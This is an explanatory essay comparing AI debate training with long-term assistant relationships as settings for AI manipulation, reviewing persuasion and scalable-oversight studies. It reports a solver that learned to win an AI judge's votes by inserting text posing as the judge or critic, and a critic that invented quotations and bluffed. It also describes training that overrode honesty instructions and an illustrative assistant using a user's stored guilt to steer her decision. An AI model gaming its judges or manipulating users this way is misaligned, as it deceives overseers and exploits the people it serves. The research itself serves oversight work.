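# Single debates and long-term assistant relationships as conditions for AI manipulation

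## A debate and an assistant relationship as settings for persuasion

In AI safety, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question before a judge, who picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. An AI assistant also argues, explains and recommends, but it may do so with the same person for months, without an opponent, and with notes on what that person said in earlier conversations. Both settings let a model try to change someone's mind, but the assistant has more room for manipulation, and how much more depends on the effect of each of these differences.

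### What debate is for

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. People, or other models standing in for them, rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This depends on judges who can tell good work from bad. A person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise a good one, but a long answer may contain a flaw too subtle for any rater to find alone. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the everyday example of coding systems that edit tests so that they always pass, and names debate as one of the primary approaches to the problem.

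In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and the model learns it by playing against copies of itself.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point they still dispute, without considering every possible destination.

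The hope that debate scales draws on a mathematical analogy. Let H be a judge who can check a statement with a feasible (polynomial) amount of work. If one system offers an answer x to a question q, the judge can settle whether some answer passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). Questions of this form make up the complexity class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the judge can settle whether some answer survives every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another alternation, and with polynomially many rounds the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The result assumes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. With human judges, debate depends on the empirical claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

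Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the systems can simply state their answers without going on to debate them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how a company might use the trained model. One copy would help the company's researchers plan their work but would be unable to run code. It could influence the world only by persuading people, so the company would log its conversations and monitor them for attempts at manipulation, among other things. Debate-based training would continue throughout, and the plan excludes questions that depend on value judgments. Even for this narrow use, Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case that the model would be safe.

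Training models through debate could teach them to manipulate, because a judge can reward only what convinces the judge. If sound arguments convince best, training produces honest debaters, but if flattering the judge's existing beliefs also works, training strengthens that too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this failure judge hacking. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The same model might later advise ordinary users, who have no second system to object to what it says. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on models trained through debate with AI feedback, but leaves the effect of such training on persuasion and deception to future work.

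### Persuasion and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes two senses of persuasion. The broad sense covers almost any way of changing someone's mind. The narrow sense, rational persuasion, means giving someone reasons they can reflect on and evaluate. Susser and colleagues prefer the narrow sense, but experiments on AI require the broad one because they mostly record whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and much less often how the change came about. Persuasion here therefore means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means, and manipulation is one of the unfair kinds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes the same distinction.

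Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation unfair. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most accounts under three ideas: manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people, or puts pressure on them short of coercion. Each has trouble with examples that suit another. The trickery account misses nagging, which pressures people without deceiving them, and the pressure account misses Iago, who controls Othello by deceiving him. Taken literally, the idea of bypassing reason fits subliminal advertising (if it worked as people imagine) but not the guilt trip, which the victim usually notices and thinks about. A workable definition that draws on all three is that manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, often covertly, and that the person would not endorse if they understood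 it.

Suppose a woman has talked with an assistant most evenings since the spring and now asks it whether to take a job in another city. The assistant compares the salary with local rents, points out that the contract begins with six months' probation, and says that on balance it would turn the offer down. This is fair persuasion, because she can check each point and discount the advice. Now suppose the assistant also has a stored note that she feels guilty about missing her sister's wedding years ago for a work trip. Just before she decides, it tries to tip the decision by asking, as if in passing, whether she and her sister ever made up. The question is manipulative, even though nothing in it is false, because it works through guilt that has no bearing on this job and works best if she never sees why the subject came up. Susser and colleagues show that a manipulator need not plant any false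 belief, using a similar case in which one partner in a quarrel subtly mentions an unrelated source of guilt to wear the other down.

The same question about the sister could be simple kindness, and a transcript might not show whether it was kindness or manipulation. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires an intention to hide the influence, which is awkward to test for in a language model. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view Noggle summarises, sets a weaker condition. He holds that manipulators are negligent because they influence people without caring whether their method shows those people reasons to do what the manipulators want. If training shaped a model to produce whatever convinces people, regardless of why it convinces them, the model would come close to that description even without intending to hide anything.

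Open pressure, where the user can see what the assistant is trying to do, is a harder case. An assistant might tell its user, for example, that it would be hurt if she stopped talking to it. Susser and colleagues would deny that this is manipulation. They would call it coercion if she can't resist, and if she can, they would say that a bad reason has moved her. Ordinary usage and many of the philosophers in Noggle's survey would count it as manipulation. The dispute matters particularly for long relationships. Noggle opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including continual nagging, threatening to withdraw one's friendship, and making someone doubt her own judgment so that she relies on one's advice. These three need a shared past or the prospect of a shared future, so it is difficult to see how a debater could use them on a judge it meets once. A definition that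 required secrecy would leave out the first two.

### Skill, conditions and motive

The manipulation in the job offer example depended on the assistant's ability to phrase a question that would work on this woman, the stored note about her sister, and something that made the assistant steer her towards staying. If any one of these had been missing, the manipulation wouldn't have happened, at least not in that form.

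Ability means a model's skill at changing people's minds. The conditions include the stored note, how long the user and the model have been interacting, the user's trust, and the absence of an opponent. Motive means whatever directs the skill toward an end, such as an operator's instruction, a habit that training rewarded, or a goal the model acquired without anyone intending it. A model can have a motive in this sense whether or not it has feelings or consciousness.

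Debate training could plausibly make a model more skilled at persuasion, and it might also leave the model with a habit of arguing to win. An assistant works under different conditions, so whether the skill or the habit would carry over to conversations with users is a separate empirical question. An experiment on one of these matters may provide little evidence about the others. Most persuasion studies instruct the model to persuade, so their results show its skill under the conditions of the experiment but not whether it would have tried to persuade unprompted.

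Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. In one condition, they gave a Gemini model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues. In another, they gave it a covert goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards instead of talking to a model. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative cues (propensity) and, separately, how far participants changed their beliefs and behaviour (efficacy). Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. A count of attempts is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of harm, and a large change of opinion is weak evidence that the model used manipulation. Because the researchers supplied the covert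 goal even in the second condition, the experiments can show which methods a model chooses but not whether it would develop such a goal by itself.

### The two settings compared

Conditions are where a debate and an assistant relationship differ most plainly.

| | Debate before a judge | Assistant relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One exchange of short statements, up to a limit | Repeated conversations over days to months |
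| Opponent | A second system that gains by exposing errors | Usually none, though the user may look elsewhere |
| Knowledge of the listener | Little about the individual; training can teach what sways judges in general | Whatever the user discloses or the model infers |
| Memory | Each debate is an independent game | Stored information from earlier conversations, if the product has memory |
| Beliefs at stake | The judge's verdict on a question, usually not a personal one | The user's own opinions, plans and decisions |
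| Listener's trust | The judge knows that both sides are trying to win | Trust may grow with use, and the user may expect help, not advocacy |
| Feedback to the model | A win or a loss | Ratings of replies by people or other models, and possibly signals from users |

Real cases don't always fit into one column. Some assistants keep no memory, and in the vacation example the judge is also the person who will take the trip.

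In what debate researchers call consultancy, a single AI with no opponent argues to a judge for an assigned answer, and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. It also notes that judges in experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Unlike a consultant, an assistant is not ordinarily assigned a side. Its user can also drop the subject and return to it another day, after asking a friend.

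Memory changes an AI's incentives as well as the information it has. Irving and colleagues argued that remembering earlier debates would not change a debater's best strategy, because in a repeated zero-sum game a debater does at least as well by treating each game separately. Their argument concerns perfect play, and an imperfect debater that kept facing the same judge might still benefit from learning that judge's weaknesses. The argument doesn't apply to an assistant, because its relationship with a user is not a zero-sum game, and giving her good advice could make her more receptive to bad advice months later.

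### How researchers measure persuasion

In the usual persuasion experiment, people state their opinion, a persuader tries to change it, and they state it again. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. In its first study, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, lasting a median of 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and rated the proposal again.

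A second rating can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the persuader, so the researchers also needed a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average agreement after the conversation, adjusted for their initial ratings. If otherwise similar groups finish at 62 and 50, the effect is 12 percentage points. This does not mean that 12% of people changed their minds, because a few large shifts can produce the same average as many small ones.

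The choice of control group affects what a study's measured effect means. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that were themselves one-sided, so their comparison isolates what a conversation adds to slanted reading material. Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral chat as the control, so their figure includes the effect of everything the persuader told people. A point in one study is therefore not equivalent to a point in the other. Some studies also measure what participants do, for instance by letting them give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

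In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their three attitude studies, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals again, five to ten months after the original conversation. Among the conversations they could re-survey, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains, was 14%. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all of these people had talked with a stranger, and that existing relationships can make text messages unusually effective.

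Research on debate mostly uses a different measure, the judge's accuracy, because the experimenters pick questions to which they know the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* counts how often a debate corrected judges who began with the wrong answer and how often it misled those who began with the right one. Policy questions seldom have a known correct answer, so a shift of 12 points on one shows that a persuader was effective, but not whether the listeners were better informed afterwards or had been manipulated.

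## What debate before a judge rewards and what restrains it

Research debates follow stricter rules than the argument over Alaska and Bali. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that several later experiments adapted. Most of its debaters came from New York University's debate team and stood in for future AI systems that would argue better than the models of 2023.

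### One debate from question to reward

The judge must answer a question about a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters without reading it, choosing between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) draws on the same collection of stories. For one question, the judge must decide whether a family is travelling together as missionaries hoping to colonise new planets or to make money.

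Under Michael and colleagues' rules, a debate goes like this:

1. The experimenters randomly give each debater one of the answers to defend. Both debaters can read the story.
2. The judge states how likely each answer seems, which at this stage is nearly always close to 50%.
3. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time. A speech can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotation from the story. The software highlights exact quotations so that the judge knows they are genuine.
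4. The judge gives new probabilities and can comment or ask questions. The debaters see all of this and reply in turn.
5. After each round, the judge either stops or accepts a small penalty to hear more. The probabilities at the end are the verdict.

The highlighting shows only that the words appear in the story. In the debate about the family, one debater quoted the grandfather's remark about the hundred million dollars he had made as evidence that the trip was for profit. The other replied that the grandfather was voicing a personal grievance. The judge had to choose between these readings without seeing the rest of the scene.

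A debater scores log₂ p, where p is the final probability the judge gives the debater's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The judge scores log₂ p* − 0.05t, where p* is the final probability of the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose the judge continues twice and stops at 80% for the missionaries. The debater defending that answer scores −0.32 and the opponent scores −2.32. The judge scores −0.42 if the missionaries are the correct answer and −2.42 if they aren't.

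Michael and colleagues' debaters competed for places on a leaderboard. Arnesen and colleagues went further and trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. A second model acted as judge, and its average confidence in the answer that a speech defended became that speech's reward, r. Training moved the model's probability of preferring the first version to the second towards σ(7(r₁ − r₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, the target is about 80%, so even a modest difference in the judge's confidence trains the model to strongly prefer the more convincing speech.

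### What a debater can learn about its listener

A debater can learn from this reward to find good evidence and explain it clearly, but it can also learn that judges like long answers or technical words. Arnesen and colleagues' model had to defend the wrong answer as often as the right one, so it also practised arguing for whichever side it was assigned.

Debaters in these experiments learned much less about the judge than a long-term assistant can learn about its user. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recorded what each judge believed beforehand but kept this from the debaters. Michael and colleagues' debaters could see the judge's doubts develop during a debate and respond to them, but they didn't learn who the judge was until it was over. Nobody in these experiments told a debater anything personal in confidence.

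A reward based on the verdict in a single debate also could not teach a model to invest in a relationship, because training cannot favour a speech that loses that verdict but earns the judge's trust for the next debate. If an assistant admitted a small mistake in March and so seemed more credible in June, it would be using a tactic that debate training could not have reinforced.

However, the judge is less of a stranger to the debater in training than in a single debate. If the judge is a model that never changes, the debater argues before it thousands of times, and the debater's weights retain whatever worked. Arnesen and colleagues tested whether their models had adapted to one judge by showing the same speeches to a different judge model, GPT-4o. Debaters' success with the two judges was almost perfectly correlated (0.98). For models trained to persuade without an opponent, the correlation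 was only 0.51, which suggests that these models had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

Outside the laboratory, debaters may know more about their listeners. Michael and colleagues point out that a debate system answering real users' questions would need to know why a user was asking and what she cared about, perhaps from a user profile. They warn that the debaters might then persuade her to frame the question in a way that worked against her interests.

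### Removing the opponent

Consultancy also has a judge and a hidden story, but only one expert, who argues for the correct answer half the time. Michael and colleagues let this consultant write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge had as much to read as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one unreliable expert tries to satisfy a person who can't check the answer. It is also the closest measured setup to an assistant advising a user alone.

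With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote it. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in 8% of the mistakes in both settings, which is only about two of the about 25 mistakes in each.

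Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were correct more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then made the models more persuasive without retraining them. For each speech, the model wrote up to 16 candidates, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debate again outperformed consultancy, by ten points with human judges and by more than 20 with AI judges.

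Khan and colleagues also compared weaker and stronger persuaders, using the same method of selecting convincing speeches for debaters and for consultants, who had no opponent. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, because the consultants defending wrong answers gained more. This is probably the most important result in the debate literature for anyone worried about assistants, although it comes from a reading task in which the judge depended on the debaters or consultants for every fact.

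*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the same passage as the debaters, so some of the benefit comes from finding evidence and not from exposing bad arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer, on all of them. But on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, judges who read a debate did little or no better than judges who answered alone. An opponent can therefore limit the damage a lone persuader does without making the judge more accurate than it would be by itself.

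Unlike Michael and colleagues' judges, people often come to a question with opinions of their own. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) addressed this by recruiting judges with strong and differing beliefs about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* took a similar approach with ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Roughly half the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three speeches of up to 100 words each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

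The 16-point rise is less impressive than it sounds because accuracy started at only 41%. If the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing could not have raised its accuracy.

| Experiment | Who argued | Judges | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled human debaters | People | 84% | 74% |
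| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 speeches | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 speeches | AI models | 76% | 54% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, at several stages of training | GPT-4 Turbo, retrained to judge | 77% | 68% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 57.6% | 48.8% |

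The same 2026 experiments also tested Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, with instructions to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. After a consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it held the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it held the false one. After a debate, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. The lone consultant, who argued for each side equally often, moved the judge in both directions, while a debate left it slightly more settled in its initial view. A model instructed to hold a belief is weak evidence about people, but the pattern shows that an opponent can also keep a mistaken belief from being corrected.

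### Rebuttal and the other side of the case

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each side would expose the other's errors. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by adding the parts of a debate one at a time. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. Accuracy was 72% when the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two assessments. It was 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's. It was 77% in a full debate, where each side could reply to the other.

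Seven of the nine points came from hearing both cases, and at most two from the replies. Debates with only one speech per side, where no reply was possible, produced equally accurate verdicts. If this also held for people, a user who asked someone else for the best case against her assistant's advice might get much of the protection an opponent gives, even if nobody rebutted the assistant. But she would have to think to ask, and a skilful manipulator could make the question seem settled.

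Having an opponent also changed what the models learned. During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The debater's speeches ended up with almost twice as many quoted words. The consultant also became more convincing, and the judge accepted its answer 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The consultant quoted less as training went on (though this trend was barely significant), and by the end 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that empty repetition is easier to notice when the judge also sees a better-supported speech.

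### What stronger trained debaters have shown

Arnesen and colleagues assigned a small model one of two written answers to defend. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* had a far more capable Gemini model solve competition-style mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver with no critic.

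The solver trained without a critic soon learned to win votes without being right. It began inserting passages written as if by the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not develop these tricks. Its accuracy peaked about two points higher and, unlike the lone solver's, did not then decline. Earlier experiments had mostly tested whether an opponent helps a judge assess a finished set of arguments. This one shows that an opponent can also stop a persuader from learning to exploit the judge.

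In early trials without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at great length, which the judge mistook for quality. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but with an even weaker judge the critic still invented quotations and bluffed, and the judge often believed it. The researchers think models will probably learn to exploit the judge in debate training unless something restricts them. They also report that Wells and colleagues (2026), in a similar experiment with a different model, saw solutions become more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

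For a model that might later become an assistant, it may matter more that the reward can override instructions. One version of the critic's instructions was to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned it nothing. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training also taught it to ignore that instruction and solve the problems correctly. Both results concern mathematics and an AI judge, but they suggest that an instruction to be honest gives little protection during training if the reward favours something else.

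### Rhetoric that gets past an opponent

Human judges can also be influenced by a trick after hearing both sides. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people one debate each about which of two suspects was the culprit in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in one of four ways: repeating an early piece of information to anchor the judge's view, including a logical fallacy, adding jargon, or making the speeches longer. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

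When one side used a device, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the difference between how often judges chose a side when it used a device and how often they chose it when its opponent did. All four devices seemed to help, but too few people saw each one to establish its effect separately.

This experiment probably overstates how well rhetoric works against an active opponent. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent couldn't point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. They also kept only the rewritten debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They did show that a prepared case for the other side doesn't by itself cancel a rhetorical advantage, and a user talking to an assistant usually lacks even that.

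### How close a consultant comes to an assistant

A consultant who must argue for a wrong answer half the time is a much worse adviser than any assistant people would keep using. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* objects that this requirement can make consultancy artificially weak, because a consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have endorsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. Their consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

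The judge found this consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the same choice, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was therefore no better with an opponent, and it was worse on tasks with a hidden article. This means someone with a reliable adviser loses little by hearing only one side on most questions, but she loses a great deal when the adviser is mistaken or has a reason to mislead her. The comparison with an assistant is still imperfect, because Kenton and colleagues took these cases from their assigned-answer experiments, in which the consultant was instructed to convince the judge.

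Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared AI and human persuaders arguing for true and false answers without an opponent, and found that being right helped the AI less than it helped the humans. When participants were unsure of the answer, the AI was as persuasive arguing for false answers as for true ones. It had relatively less success with falsehoods when participants were already confident of the truth. People tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know, so they are often in the more vulnerable position.

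In other respects, consultancy may understate how dangerous a lone adviser could be. The judge knows that the consultant may be lying and tries to catch it out. Judges in Michael and colleagues' study said consultancies were harder than debates because they could never be sure whether the consultant was hiding something. A user who expects help has less reason to be suspicious, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that consultancy can already induce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. However, the user can look things up, while a judge in a hidden-story experiment is not allowed to read the story.

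Consultancy experiments measure the effect of removing an opponent, but they leave out the trust, memory and personal stakes of a long-term assistant relationship. The judge and the consultant have no shared past, and the question is about a story or a mathematics problem, not whether the judge should take a job in another city. If trust, memory and personal stakes add to a lone persuader's influence, estimates from consultancy will be too low for a long-term user. They may be too high if familiarity teaches people to recognise an assistant's mistakes.

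### Winning before an audience

Contests between AI and human debaters look like a more direct test of persuasive skill. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it. Five independent raters then read an anonymised version of the debate and chose a winner. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters generally scored it above the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about equal to them for convincingness, evidence and originality.

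A win rate of 51.2% means that the model was about as good as its opponents, not that it persuaded 51.2% of the raters of anything. Two brilliant speakers arguing opposite sides might leave an audience's average opinion unchanged, and so might two dull ones. The win rate would be the same in both cases, but the effect on a listener who heard only one speaker could be large if that speaker was brilliant and negligible if the speaker was dull.

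A rater can also admire a case without accepting it, as people do when they judge a school debate. Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters for their own opinion before and after the debate, and these opinions tended to move towards the side the rater chose as the winner, whether it was the model or a human. But the same person gave the opinions and chose the winner, so the winning speeches may have changed some raters' minds, while other raters may have chosen the side they had already come to agree with.

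The speakers had no reason to change their minds, because each had a side to defend. In a conversation with an assistant, the person whose opinion might change is also the one replying. She can raise the objection that matters most to her, which a speaker addressing five raters might never have thought of, and the assistant can then concentrate on it.

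## What one conversation with a stranger can achieve

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured this more direct form of persuasion, where the person replying is also the one whose opinion might change. In their experiments, AI models held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The models had no memory of these people and no relationship with them, so the results give a baseline for persuasive skill, and trust, memory or personal information might add to it.

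### Debating champions against AI

In the experiments on policy proposals, human persuaders waited online so that the software could match each arriving participant with a person or an AI. The two sides took strict turns. Participants could leave after the second turn, and conversations lasted a median of six turns and at most ten. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. They also disabled copying and pasting, so human persuaders had to write every message themselves during the conversation.

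The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by supplying information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debating champions, and all except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
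| Selected laypeople | 87 | The best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice; a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, about eight paid hours of research and five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

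Every elite debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best. When the researchers pooled the three attitude studies, AI still beat them by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Compared only with the AI models in the same study, the debaters were 6.0 points behind.

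The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also read what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. The debaters improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance (−0.5 to 2.5), and remained 4.1 points behind the AI in the second study. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. Even the most persuasive person, a coached debater, reached only 9.9 points, compared with the AI's 13.9 in the same two studies.

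The debaters had competed for almost nine years on average, but they were only about a point more persuasive than laypeople who had done well at the chat task itself, and the two groups' confidence intervals overlap. Skill at winning debates may therefore carry over only partly to changing one person's mind in conversation. This is indirect evidence about AI debate training, since models learn differently from people.

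AI's lead over the human persuaders also depended on the listener. It was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

A fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. These conversations were shorter, with a median of five turns and ten minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger donations, although it also persuaded more people to give something.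 The canvassers had to use typed chat, so the experiment can't show how they would have done face to face. The stakes were also very low. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

### Claim density

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. To find out whether this difference explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write at human length and speed. The software delayed its replies by about 92 seconds on average, and the researchers adjusted the requested length every day until the average reply was close to the debaters' in length. This constrained AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI was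 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one.

The researchers' explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, such as "The contract begins with six months' probation." A judgment like "this job isn't right for you" doesn't count. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so an increase from 5 claims to 10 is associated with about the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40.

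Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account. Constraining the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by almost 12 points out of 100. Their sense that it understood them fell by about 7 points and their enjoyment by about 6. But they found the constrained AI more humanlike, so the faster version was evidently not more persuasive because it seemed human.

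But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the constrained AI also wrote less and more slowly. Someone who waits a minute and a half for a short message has more time to think of an objection than someone who receives 300 words at once and 37 claims in about 14 minutes, which leaves less than 25 seconds per claim, including time spent writing replies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to argue back, but they found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

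Claim density explains the gap between the fast and slow versions of the AI better than it explains the tie between the slow AI and the coached debaters. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a rise of 54%, which implies that they made only four or five after coaching. The slow AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have gained more from each claim or persuaded people partly by other means.

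Even if the number of claims does persuade people, it could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without assessing any of them. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities, but the difference matters for manipulation. Giving someone 37 true and relevant reasons to consider is close to rational persuasion. But if the same 37 claims work because the listener can't keep up and assumes that so many must make a strong case, the persuader is exploiting a weakness in her judgment.

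Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. Like most users of an assistant, participants had no opponent to point out false claims.

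### Whether a longer conversation persuades more

Six turns is short compared with months of conversation, so it would help to know what each extra turn adds. The constrained and unconstrained AI had the same ten-turn limit, but one was much more persuasive than the other. This suggests that what the model fits into each turn matters more than the number of turns allowed.

Comparisons between conversations and single messages give mixed results. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that talking with a model persuaded people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from it, a gain of about three points. The message still had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations also contain more text, so the gain may not come from the exchange itself.

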